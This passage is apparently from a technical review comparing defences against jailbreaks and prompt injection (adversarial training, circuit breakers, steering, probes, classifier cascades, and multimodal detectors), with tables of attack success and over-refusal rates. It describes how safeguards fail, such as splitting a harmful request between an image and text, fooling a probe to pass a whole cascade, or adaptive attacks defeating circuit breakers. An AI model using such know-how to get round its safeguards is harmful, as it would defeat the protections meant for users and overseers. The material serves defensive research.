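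It is also unsettled whether training needs an attacker in the loop. ACT trains on fixed pairs of prompts, and *CounterSteer* computes its steering vector by comparing averages. Neither method searches for attacks during training, yet each held up fairly well against some adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues would probably reply that those attackers were too weak. They argue that evaluators should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing budget, because the purpose is to learn whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break it. The result for ACT on GPT-OSS-20B supports them, since the trained attacker did no better than stored attacks. There is strong evidence that training on a fixed set of attacks is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that in-loop training solves the problem for language models.

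Some recent methods use a language model as the attacker during training, which can produce readable attacks instead of small perturbations. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker revises its messages over several turns based on the defender's answers. It first trains on its own curriculum, because otherwise the defender can block most attacks and leave it few successes to learn from. AdvGame, an earlier method from Paulus and colleagues, also updates two separate models, using comparisons between better and worse responses.

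*CoER* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection. The attacker first learns to imitate successful attacks by stronger models, including the failed attempts and later revisions. The defender then trains against both the current attacker and stored earlier versions of it, since training against only the current one could make the defender forget how to handle old attacks. A final stage uses the stored attackers to find remaining weaknesses and trains the defender on verified examples of better behaviour.

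These methods search a space much closer to the one real attackers use. They could still overfit to the habits of a particular attacker, as AlphaSteer did to particular families of jailbreak. A convincing test would need attackers who come from outside the training process, know how the defence works and have time to revise their attempts. Preferably, some of them would be people.

### The models behind these results

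Most of the jailbreak evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used three models of 7 or 8 billion, and Hu and colleagues used one of 8 billion and one of 14 billion. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested models ranging from 1.7 to 20 billion. *CounterSteer* includes a model of about 106 billion parameters, but its most thorough adaptive tests used the 20-billion and 30-billion models.

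Small models can look safer than they are because they often fail at the attacker's task, as they do at ordinary ones. In the prompt-injection tests in *CounterSteer*, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks, and injections succeeded against the undefended model 10% of the time. They succeeded almost half the time against the more capable gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

Greater ability could also help a model recognise a disguised request, so it could either strengthen or weaken a defence. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, resistance did not correlate with model size, so size alone probably does not determine how well these defences work. However, their models differed from today's in training as well as size.

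Results differ widely even between models of similar size. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the six attack families had an average success rate of 14.9% on Llama-3-8B and 59.7% on Mistral-7B when no defence was used. ACT reduced the success rate of adaptive jailbreaks to zero on Qwen3-8B but only to 33% on Gemma-4-E4B. A developer applying one of these methods to another model would therefore need to repeat the adaptive tests on it.

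Some attacks that work in these papers would be harder to carry out against a commercial service, because the company can keep the weights private, combine several defences and limit repeated attempts. But a commercial agent may read untrusted pages all day and have access to email or payments, so even an attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could matter a great deal.

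## What each defence costs in refusals, ability and computation

On Llama-3-8B, the five defences that Chen and colleagues compared had average attack scores between 3.9% and 6.0%, too close to rank. They differed much more in how many harmless requests they refused. Chen and colleagues took questions from OR-Bench that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, and had GPT-4 label each response as a refusal or an answer. The table gives the percentage refused.

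| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 49.0 | 83.3 | 35.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 38.4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| ROSI | 31.4 | 35.7 | 31.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.5 |
| Steering field | 16.6 | 20.7 | 23.3 |

Every defence at least doubled every model's refusals. The two steering methods caused the fewest refusals on all three models, and circuit breakers caused the most. Zou and colleagues claim that circuit breakers leave a model almost as useful as before. These figures are hard to reconcile with that claim, but they based it on a very different kind of test.

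### Ordinary requests and borderline ones

Circuit breakers added few refusals when Zou and colleagues tested them on 500 ordinary requests from WildChat. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B (from 11 requests to 31) and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. The adversarially trained R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

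An ordinary sample contains few borderline requests, so refusals on it can rise only slightly even when a defence refuses many of those requests. Suppose a fraction b of WildChat requests resembles OR-Bench questions and the defence doesn't affect the rest. Then the rise in refusals on WildChat should be b times the rise on OR-Bench. This gives 4.0 = 41.6b for Llama-3-8B, so b is about 10%, and 1.4 = 81.6b for Mistral-7B, so b is about 2%.

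Both models received the same 500 requests, so b should be the same for both, and the mix of requests can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also counted refusals differently. Zou and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases and, for the rerouted models, improbable text, whereas Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge refusals. The teams may also have tested different copies of the models.

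Which result matters more depends on who uses the model. Someone who mostly wants help with emails will see a refusal rate close to the WildChat figure. A nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking about malware will be refused much more often.

### Testing on the training data

XSTest, the other common test of over-refusal, gives a third picture. Hu and colleagues measured the share of its 250 safe prompts that each model answered, again in per cent:

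| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 44.4 | – |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 45.6 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2 | – |

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on XSTest, so Hu and colleagues consider the method's slightly better score on that benchmark meaningless as a comparison with the other methods. The OR-Bench result suggests that what the model learned from XSTest's prompts didn't carry over well to similar questions from another source.

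The steering field has the same problem with OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues trained it on 500 OR-Bench questions to teach it to leave activations near the boundary alone, and took some of their harmful training requests from OR-Bench's toxic set. They removed duplicates of HarmBench requests, which protects the jailbreak results but not the over-refusal results. Even if no test question appeared in training, the training questions had the same style. Each method therefore did best on the benchmark it was trained on.

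This makes the steering field's lead over circuit breakers and latent adversarial training unreliable. An ablation on Mistral-7B offers a fairer comparison. A one-step linear map in the style of AlphaSteer refused 23.8% of borderline questions, and the full steering field refused 20.7%. If both versions trained on the same questions, the full field's added complexity reduces these refusals by about three percentage points.

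The steering field raised Mistral-7B's refusals on OR-Bench from 1.7% to 20.7%, even though it was trained on OR-Bench data. The increase could easily be larger on borderline questions from a source it wasn't trained on.

As far as Hu and colleagues report, the four adversarial training methods didn't use XSTest for training, so their drop in safe prompts answered is easier to interpret. On Llama-3-8B, they answered between 111 and 116 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 165 for the undefended model. DAT, which trains on requests from a diffusion model, answered the same number as CAT, so its extra protection doesn't seem to have caused more refusals.

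The training settings make this less certain. On Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues gave the loss that preserves ordinary behaviour a weight of 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, both weights were 0.25, and DAT answered 20 fewer safe prompts than CAT. DAT also used twice as many search steps there, so the weight may not be the only reason. Still, DAT probably refuses somewhat more than CAT when everything else is equal.

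Scores from different papers are not comparable even when the benchmark is the same, so only the change from a paper's own baseline means much. Sheng and colleagues found that an undefended Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the undefended Llama-3-8B in the table answered 66.0%. This gap between two neighbouring releases is larger than the effect of any defence in the table on Llama-3-8B.

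### Refusing more of everything, or judging better

A higher refusal rate can come from a safety shift, which makes the model more cautious about everything, or it can be a side effect of the model getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues developed a way to tell these apart.

They asked a model whether it would comply with a request or refuse it, and read off the probability of each option. They asked twice, with the labels of the options swapped, and averaged the results to cancel any preference for one label. If p(x) is the probability of refusing request x without the defence and p′(x) the probability with it, the mean shift is

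E[p′(x)] − E[p(x)]

which they calculated separately for harmful and benign requests. They also measured how far apart the two groups' distributions of probabilities were, before and after.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with an average probability of 0.40 and benign ones with 0.05. One defence raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.40, so the gap between them stays at 0.35. Another raises the probability for harmful requests to 0.75 but leaves the one for benign requests at 0.05, which doubles the gap to 0.70. The two defences would score the same on a test that contains only harmful requests.

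In the experiments, safety instructions in the prompt and safety fine-tuning mostly caused a shift. Methods that had the model restate the user's intention or describe the image before answering tended to widen the gap. Adding random noise to the input did little. The next table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B's generated responses to MOSSBench, a test that includes harmless pictures and questions that look alarming.

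| | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14 | 97 |
| Restating the intention | 20 | 99 |
| Examples of refusals and answers in the prompt | 37 | 95 |
| The same examples plus fine-tuning | 65 | 77 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 90 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard and ordinary conversations | 76 | 58 |

Restating the intention improved both figures but still left 80% of harmful requests unblocked. Training on VLGuard, a dataset that concentrates on refusals, instead made the model nearly useless for benign requests. Adding 5,000 ordinary conversations to the training raised helpfulness by 37 points but lowered safety by 14. Circuit breakers and adversarial training also rely on ordinary conversations to preserve normal behaviour, so their over-refusal may depend as much on that data as on the method.

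Long and colleagues also found both effects in a text-only Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or steering. The stated probabilities only moderately predicted which defences blocked more requests in practice (rank correlation 0.59).

The nearest equivalent for these defences is to vary a method's strength and plot safety against refusals. A safety shift moves along the curve, while a better method has a better curve. Chen and colleagues did this for the steering field by varying the number of steps from 2 to 64. More steps always lowered the attack score and increased refusals, but safety improved little beyond roughly 16 to 32 steps. They chose 20 steps.

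Hu and colleagues varied the weight on ordinary behaviour and the number of search steps, and found that DAT had a better trade-off between robustness and compliance than CAT and MixAT. DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods with settings that kept compliance close to the undefended model's. But the requests used to measure robustness, which a diffusion model generated, succeeded against those earlier methods at least 77% of the time, so matching them provides little protection against this attack.

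It takes less work to match the defences' refusal rates and then compare their attack success rates. Zou and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes so that Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of WildChat requests with either probe, the same rate as with rerouting. The average attack success rate was 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the neural network and 3.1% with rerouting. At this refusal rate, rerouting was therefore the better defence against attackers who didn't know about the probes. Matching refusal rates on borderline requests instead might have ranked the defences differently.

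### Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics

Most of these defences do little damage to a model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues measured MMLU scores of 63.8% for the undefended Llama-3-8B, 63.9% with DAT, 63.7% with CAT and 63.6% with circuit breakers. Only the drops to 61.9% with latent adversarial training and 61.2% with MixAT are large enough to take seriously.

Latent adversarial training also lowered scores by 4.5 points on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered scores on the same test by 2.9 points. Both teams found that it reduces this ability more than circuit breakers do.

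Circuit breakers cause little or no loss of mathematical ability. On grade-school problems, Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.5%, and Chen and colleagues found a drop from 78.3% to 76.7%. Simko and colleagues found no loss. With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B's score on a test of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

A defence that does little harm to a Llama model can still make other models less accurate. On Qwen2.5-7B, all five defences that Chen and colleagues tested lowered mathematics accuracy by between 4.0 and 5.6 points. AlphaSteer lowered it by 4.5 points, although its developers had reported a loss of only one. DAT hardly affected Llama-3-8B but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 4.6 points on the easier ARC questions and 3.5 on the harder ones.

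Tests like these can't detect over-refusal, because school science questions don't sound dangerous. With circuit breakers, Mistral-7B's average over three ability tests fell only from 58.1% to 57.3%, but the model refused 83.3% of borderline questions. Chen and colleagues subtract the refusal rate from the average, which gives this model a utility of −26.0. This counts a point of refusal on borderline questions as equal to a point of average accuracy, although a homework helper and a medical assistant would need quite different weights.

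### Training, delay and upkeep

Circuit breakers take little computation to train. Zou and colleagues trained each model in 20 minutes on a single A100, about as long as Mazeika and colleagues needed to find one optimised string. Adversarial training takes more computation because it searches for an attack at every update. CAT's search is faster, but it still takes 20 steps in the version by Hu and colleagues.

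DAT also needs extra computation before training starts, because the model being defended has to answer 100,000 candidate requests so that a judge can pick the most effective ones. Ideally, a developer would repeat this step for each new model, although the chosen requests may transfer well enough between models to be reused.

Runtime interventions slow down answers by widely varying amounts, while rerouting and adversarial training add no delay once training is finished. Chen and colleagues report that the steering field takes 0.08 seconds for one request, 0.34 seconds for a batch of 10 and 1.23 seconds for a batch of 100, or about 0.012 seconds per request in the largest batch. The field for Llama-3-8B has only about 10 million weights, but it runs forwards and backwards 20 times.

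That delay is negligible if it occurs once per request. This seems to be the design, since the settings specify a single token position. If a developer applied the field to every generated token, a 500-token answer could take 40 seconds longer. Long and colleagues timed defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that most slowed answers to benign requests, especially those that rewrite the query first, but sped up responses to harmful requests, because a refusal is short. The average delay therefore depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful.

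| | Work before deployment | Extra work per answer | How to change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Fit a vector, matrix or small network | Small if done once, larger if repeated for each token | Change the strength or switch it off |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on labelled activations | Very little | Move the threshold or retrain the probe |
| Rerouting | Brief fine-tuning | None | Retrain, or detach the adapters |
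| Adversarial training | Fine-tuning with a search at every update | None | Retrain, or return to the earlier weights |

Steering and probes need access to activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary API can't add them. It would have to filter the text instead, or ask the provider to add them. Both are also specific to one version of the model, because a new version represents the same text with different activations. A text filter can stay in place when the model changes.

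Later fine-tuning can weaken any of these defences. A customer who fine-tunes a defended model on company documents might do this unintentionally. RepBend is known to have this weakness, and there's no obvious reason why rerouting or adversarial training would avoid it. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations that a steering vector or probe depends on. The provider can refit the vector or probe with little computation, but only if it notices the shift. The comparisons by Chen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues don't include models fine-tuned after the defence was added, so they can't show which method would last longest.

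### What developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe layered defences, and the layers differ in how they affect refusals, ability and computation. OpenAI's clearest account concerns Atlas, a browser launched in October 2025 that can act on a user's behalf. In a post on hardening Atlas against prompt injection, OpenAI says that after discovering a new class of attacks, it updated the browser with a newly adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, built from language models, to find injections that would make the agent carry out complex harmful tasks.

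Adversarial training is therefore ongoing work for OpenAI, since each new class of attack may require another round of training and another check of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't expect this work to end. Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the company thinks some attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes need far less computation than a second language model reading the same text, because Gemini has already computed the activations. However, probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. Training directly on long prompts increased the computation needed for training more than tenfold for similar results, which offsets part of the saving at runtime. The paper also only partly solves the problems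 of jailbreaks and conversations over several turns.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines separate classifiers with a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations from all layers at once. The researchers compared the probe with fine-tuned classifiers, one of them built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe was nearly as robust as the separate classifiers, and combining the two improved robustness and reduced computation.

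A refusal rate of 0.1% is too low for the academic tests to measure, since it amounts to an average of half a refusal in a sample of 500 requests. The probe also has the weakness that circuit breakers showed on OR-Bench, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Chemists and biologists would therefore have harmless requests refused more often than the WildChat figure indicates.

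The combination works because the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Suppose each detector misses 10% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and their errors are fully independent. If either one can block an answer, only 1% of jailbreaks get through, but false refusals nearly double to 0.2%. If both must agree, false refusals almost disappear, but 19% of jailbreaks get through.

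Developers can avoid much of this trade-off with a cascade, in which a probe that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a decision. If the probe flags 5% of exchanges, the classifier doesn't have to run on the other 95%. The probe's false alarms lead to extra computation instead of refusals, so developers can make the probe more sensitive. However, the classifier never sees a jailbreak that the probe misses, so an attacker who learns to fool the probe gets past the whole cascade unless the model itself refuses.

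## Whether one activation-level defence can cover text, images and speech

Probes, steering and rerouting all act on activations, and a model that accepts images or speech turns those into activations too. A developer might therefore hope to build one defence from text and use it for every type of input. This would save a lot of work because harmful multimodal data is harder to collect than harmful text (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*). Several groups say their defences cover every type of input, but they mean quite different things by this.

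### How a picture or a recording reaches the language model

Most of these models are ordinary language models with extra parts in front. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, a study of models that take text, images, audio and video. An encoder, which is a separate neural network for one type of input, turns the picture or recording x into a list of vectors. A projector then converts these into the format that the language model uses for tokens:

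e = P(E(x))

where E is the encoder and P the projector. The model joins the resulting vectors to those of the written prompt. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the picture becomes 500 vectors, the language model receives a sequence of 520 and processes all of them with the same layers.

The vectors projected from an image don't have to match any word's embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs embeddings into vectors that no user could produce by typing, but someone who can upload a picture can give the model roughly similar vectors, within the limits of what the encoder and projector can produce. An attacker with the weights can also use gradients more easily on a picture than on a sentence, because pixels can change by tiny amounts.

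Fusion models convert a picture into codes from a fixed list and add those codes to the vocabulary, so a single network learns words and pictures together.

### Why safety learned from text weakens

A picture can weaken refusal even when it has nothing to do with the request. Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three vision-language models built on Vicuna. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama-3.1-8B judged unsafe.

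| | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Blank picture | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Picture with random noise added | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Caption instead of the picture | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Adding a blank picture to a request weakens a model's safety behaviour about as much as adding a real one, while a caption has very little effect, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues think the cause is that developers train the image encoder and the language model separately. When they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions, requests with a picture formed a different cluster from requests without one. Safety training covered the text-only cluster, and adding a picture shifts the activations away from it.

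The effect was smaller on 330 written jailbreaks paired with photographs, because these prompts already got past some of the model's safety training on their own. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of them without a picture and 21.5% with one.

A harmful request can also be split between inputs, such as text and a picture that each look harmless alone. Wang and colleagues converted 520 harmful written requests and 500 benign ones into 11 forms each. Some forms put the whole request into writing on an image, writing in a video, or synthetic speech, while others divided it between text and another type of input. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about 97% of the harmful requests when the whole request came in one type of input, but fewer than 80% when it was split. MiniCPM-o-2.6, another multimodal model, refused only about half of the split harmful requests.

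Wang and colleagues then looked for the refusal signal inside Qwen2.5-Omni. They calculated a refusal vector v from text alone and measured, at each layer,

p(x) = (h(x) − μ)·v / |v|²

where h(x) is the activation and μ is the mean activation of harmless text. The average harmless text scores 0 and the average harmful text scores 1. Requests in a single form stayed above 0.9 after layer 16, whatever the form. Split requests reached about 0.95 at layer 12, fell sharply, and only recovered to about 0.7.

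The signal could be weaker for split requests because the refusal vector points in a different direction or because it is shorter. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate refusal vector for each form of request. The speech vector had a cosine of 0.97 with the text vector and almost exactly the same length. The vectors for split requests had cosines of 0.73 to 0.86 with the text vector, but only 45% to 72% of its length. They calculated that length accounts for 88% of the variation in the signal. A defender may therefore be able to strengthen the existing signal instead of finding a new one.

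The experiment has two weaknesses. The pictures showed writing, so the model may have read the words and treated them as text. Similarity to the text activations was above 0.85 through most layers for these pictures, but it dropped to about 0.6 in later layers when Wang and colleagues used generated illustrations of the same requests. Splitting a request also makes the model combine two pieces of information, which could weaken refusal even if both pieces were text. A control that split each request between two written passages would show how much mixing input types matters.

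### Three meanings of "modality-agnostic"

A modality is a type of input, and a modality-agnostic defence is supposed to work for any of them. Published claims of this kind fall into three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- **Shared procedure.** The developer follows the same steps for text, images and speech, but fits new parameters for each.
- **Shared parameters.** One fitted defence handles several types of input, with at most a new threshold for each. Its training data may include all of them.
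- **Transfer.** A defence works on a type of input that was missing from its training data.

A shared procedure saves design work, but the developer still needs harmful and harmless examples of every input type. Shared parameters make a defence easier to maintain. Only transfer removes the need for new harmful examples or gives any reason to trust the defence on input types its developers have not yet considered.

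### Detectors with a shared procedure

The broadest detector of this kind is OMNIGUARD, from Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*. (*OmniGuard* (2025) describes an unrelated system with almost the same name, a separate guard model that reads text, images, video and audio and writes a verdict with reasons.) Verma and colleagues first look for a layer where the model represents the same content similarly in different forms. For each layer they calculate

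U = average cosine of matching pairs − average cosine of mismatched pairs

Each layer's score, U, is the similarity between its activations for matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption or a recording and its transcript, minus the similarity for mismatched pairs. The subtraction corrects for layers that make all inputs look alike. A small neural network is then trained on activations from the layer with the highest U to predict whether a prompt is harmful.

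The chosen layers were layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B for text, layer 22 of Molmo-7B for images and layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni-8B for speech. Each had its own classifier and training data. The three defences share a procedure, but the experiments don't test whether one classifier could handle all three types of input.

OMNIGUARD detected 88.3% of harmful image prompts and reached 93.1% accuracy on speech. Like other probes, it needs very little computation. However, Verma and colleagues describe all the image test sets as harmful, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary images is unknown. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on those sets. The image training data contained 3,024 harmful examples and only 517 harmless ones, which could make the detector flag too many harmless images. It doesn't flag everything, though, since it caught just 0.4% of images containing requests in one encoded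 form.

Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for concern about OMNIGUARD, although they tested it as a rival to their own method. It cut the share of benign text requests that Baichuan-Omni-1.5 accepted from 73% to 18%, but hardly changed how Qwen2.5-Omni responded to benign or harmful text. Evidently, it needs to be checked on each model.

The speech results are more informative because one of the test sets also contains harmless comments. On that set, accuracy was 82.0% for speech, compared with 93.2% for a text version on the larger Llama model. Verma and colleagues used the same text-to-speech program for the training data and that test set. On a separate benchmark of 350 spoken prompts, accuracy was 91.1%. Neither result shows how the detector would handle accents, background noise or a recording optimised to fool it.

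### A shared design that needs calibration

SALLIE detects jailbreaks and prompt injections in text or images. The abstract of the paper's first version, from April 2026, calls the method "modal-agnostic". In the later version, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) make a narrower claim about a common architecture and examine how much of it they have to adjust.

The detector runs the model once on the input, without generating an answer, and takes the activation of the last token at each layer. It compares this with stored activations from about 65,000 labelled examples of text and images, and finds the k most similar. If m(ℓ) of those k neighbours at layer ℓ are malicious, the score is

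p̄ = average over the chosen layers of m(ℓ)/k

The detector flags the input if p̄ reaches a threshold. It can use the same stored examples for text and images, but Azov and colleagues choose k, the layers, the threshold and any compression of the activations separately for each modality.

Those settings can differ greatly between input types. For text on Phi-3.5, the detector takes five neighbours from each of 16 layers and flags a prompt if about 52 of the 80 are malicious. For images on the same model, it takes 11 neighbours from each of eight layers and flags a prompt if about 6 of the 88 are malicious. On Gemma-3, the best layers for text are the first 17 and the best for images are the last 17, with no overlap. These differences make it hard to describe the method as one detector using a signal common to text and images.

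Azov and colleagues also tested whether settings found on some models work on others. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| | Reused settings | New threshold only | All settings refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
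| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

Gemma-4-E2B was not used to choose the reused settings, so its improvement from 0.68 to 0.98 with a new threshold is a fair test. But the settings were reused only within the same type of input, whether images or text, and the stored activations came from Gemma-4. The improvement is therefore useful evidence for developers that a design carries over between models, but it is not evidence of transfer from text to images.

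A defence can score well overall and still fail completely on one set of attacks. The Gemma-3 version missed 1% of the attacks in one collection of visual prompt injections and all 140 in another. The Phi-3.5 version caught every attack in both. SmolVLM2, the smallest model, did badly with every method of choosing the settings. Azov and colleagues suggest that differences in safety training may partly explain these results, but the models also differ in size, architecture and data.

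Calibration can also fail after deployment. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of harmless validation examples, but the fully calibrated Phi-3.5 detector wrongly flagged 11% of harmless test images. Many of the malicious test images showed writing, while the harmless ones came from visual question-answering benchmarks, so some of a detector's score might also come from recognising the style of picture.

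The same study tests two other activation-based detectors. HiddenDetect, which monitors hidden states for jailbreaks, had an F1 of 0.65 on text and 0.11 on images, where it missed every jailbreak. Its threshold came from the same strict rule on false alarms, so a looser threshold might have caught more. Representational contrastive scoring, or RCS, learns a projection of the activations that separates harmful from harmless inputs, then compares a new input's distances to examples of each. On Phi-3.5 it reached 0.97 on images, about the same as SALLIE, but wrongly flagged 32% of harmless text. Azov and colleagues ran both detectors themselves, so these results are better evidence that calibration matters than of which method is best.

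### Undoing the shift at runtime

A defence could also remove the shift that the picture causes and rely on the model's existing safety training. Liu and colleagues call their version Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM. For a request with a picture, they calculate

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

where h_o is the activation for the original request and picture, h_t the activation for the text alone, and h_c the activation for the text with a meaningless picture. With α = 1, this is the same as

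h* = h_t + (h_o − h_c)

The model therefore gets the activation it would have had for text alone, plus whatever the real picture adds beyond a meaningless one. (A later formula in the paper subtracts the correction instead of adding it, which conflicts with the derivation and is probably a mistake.)

One version calculates a separate correction for each request, which requires extra passes through the model. It reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.9% for text alone. A simpler version derives one correction from a set of examples and applies it to every request, which reduced the rate to 5.4%. Both versions act on the last token at every layer. When Liu and colleagues limited the simpler version to layers 5 to 24, the unsafe rate rose to 16.9%.

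Reversing the shift restored refusal, which supports the idea that the shift causes unsafe answers. But the single correction may also work by ordinary steering. Most of the examples used to compute it were harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse as text and answer when a picture is present, so the difference h_t − h_c would contain some of the refusal direction.

In the invented example from the discussion of steering, suppose the average harmful request is at (1, 4) as text and (3, 2) with a blank picture. The correction is then (−2, 2). It would move a harmless question about a photograph from (3, 0.8) to (1, 2.8), past the refusal threshold of 2.5. Correcting each request separately should reduce this problem, because the correction for a harmless question would then be based on that question.

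Ordinary performance fell only slightly. With the separate corrections, LLaVA-7B's accuracy on school science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%, and its score on a test of conversations about pictures fell from 79.2 to 77.3. Neither test is well suited to detecting over-refusal.

VLSafe is also an easy case for this method, because all the harm is in the words. A system that discarded the picture would do even better. CMRM's results don't cover requests split between a picture and harmless-looking words. In those requests, the text-only activation h_t contains no sign of harm, so the defence depends entirely on the part that the picture adds.

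CMRM needs no harmful pictures, but the developer still has to calculate a separate correction for each type of input, so only the procedure is currently shared between them. Someone could presumably build a version for speech from silent recordings. Liu and colleagues showed that a correction calculated on VLSafe helps with other written jailbreaks, reducing LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on those from 21.5% to 6.1%.

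### Training one defence on several types of input

Circuit breakers provide the clearest evidence that a defence trained into parameters shared by text and images can cover both. Zou and colleagues applied their rerouting loss to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, training on their text data, synthetic harmful examples that included images, and ordinary conversations about images. They then attacked the model on 133 harmful behaviours, using images optimised through its gradients, and checked the answers by hand. The model with circuit breakers complied 84% less often than the original model and 85% less often than the original model with a safety instruction in its prompt, so the instruction alone did almost nothing. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability with images changed by less than 0.5%.

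The 84% is a relative reduction, so if the original model had complied with half of the requests, the defended model would still comply with 8% of all requests. This is still an impressive result, because robust image recognition remains unsolved after years of research. Rerouting doesn't have to solve that problem, because it only has to stop the language model from producing harmful text, even if the encoder misreads the picture completely.

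The attack may also have been easy for circuit breakers to stop. Zou and colleagues optimised each picture to make the model start with a compliant phrase, but circuit breakers are meant to work after the model has started to comply. An attacker who optimised for a complete harmful answer might do better. Adaptive attacks on text have defeated circuit breakers, and there is no obvious reason to expect adaptive attacks with pictures to be harder.

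The experiment doesn't show transfer to images, because the training included them. Rando and colleagues (2024) reported that circuit breakers trained only on text partly carried over to images in a fusion model. Fusion models may be a favourable case for transfer, because they learn text and images in one network.

OmniSteer, from Wang and colleagues, covers more types of input with one set of parameters. It starts with the refusal vectors v₁, …, v_m for text, images, speech, video and combinations of them, and finds the direction u of length 1 that maximises

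Σ (u·vᵢ)²

The direction u is the one that best fits all the refusal vectors. At each chosen layer, a small network computes from the activation how far to push it along u. The network is trained to move activations from harmful requests past one threshold and keep those from harmless requests below another, with a penalty on large pushes. The training data contained text, speech, text with images and text with video.

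Refusals of harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%, averaged over three models and all the safety tests. The tests that combined text and audio with an image or a video are the most interesting, because training included no three-way combinations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| | Text, image and audio: before | After | Text, video and audio: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
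| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.5 | 99.9 | 53.7 | 100.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 64.4 | 99.0 | 54.8 | 99.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 25.5 | 40.9 | 58.4 | 54.9 |

Two of the models refused nearly all harmful requests, while the third improved on one combination and got slightly worse on the other. A model that refused all mixed inputs could also score near 100%, but Qwen2.5-Omni doesn't seem to have done this, since its accuracy on ordinary questions about combined inputs rose from 40.4% to 42.5%. It did refuse more harmless requests on simpler inputs, accepting 77% of text requests and 76% of spoken ones, both down from 86%.

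OmniSteer is therefore good evidence that shared parameters can work on some models. They transferred partially to new combinations of components that had each appeared in training.

### Refusal directions learned from text alone

A direct test of transfer would take a refusal direction from text and use it on pictures. D'Incà and colleagues did this with three vision-language models. They steered each activation by

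h′ = h + α(h·d)d

where d is the text refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A larger component along d gives a larger push. At most layers, the models then refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, which shows that some of the signal transfers. But over-refusal was severe at some layers. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of requests to describe safe pictures.

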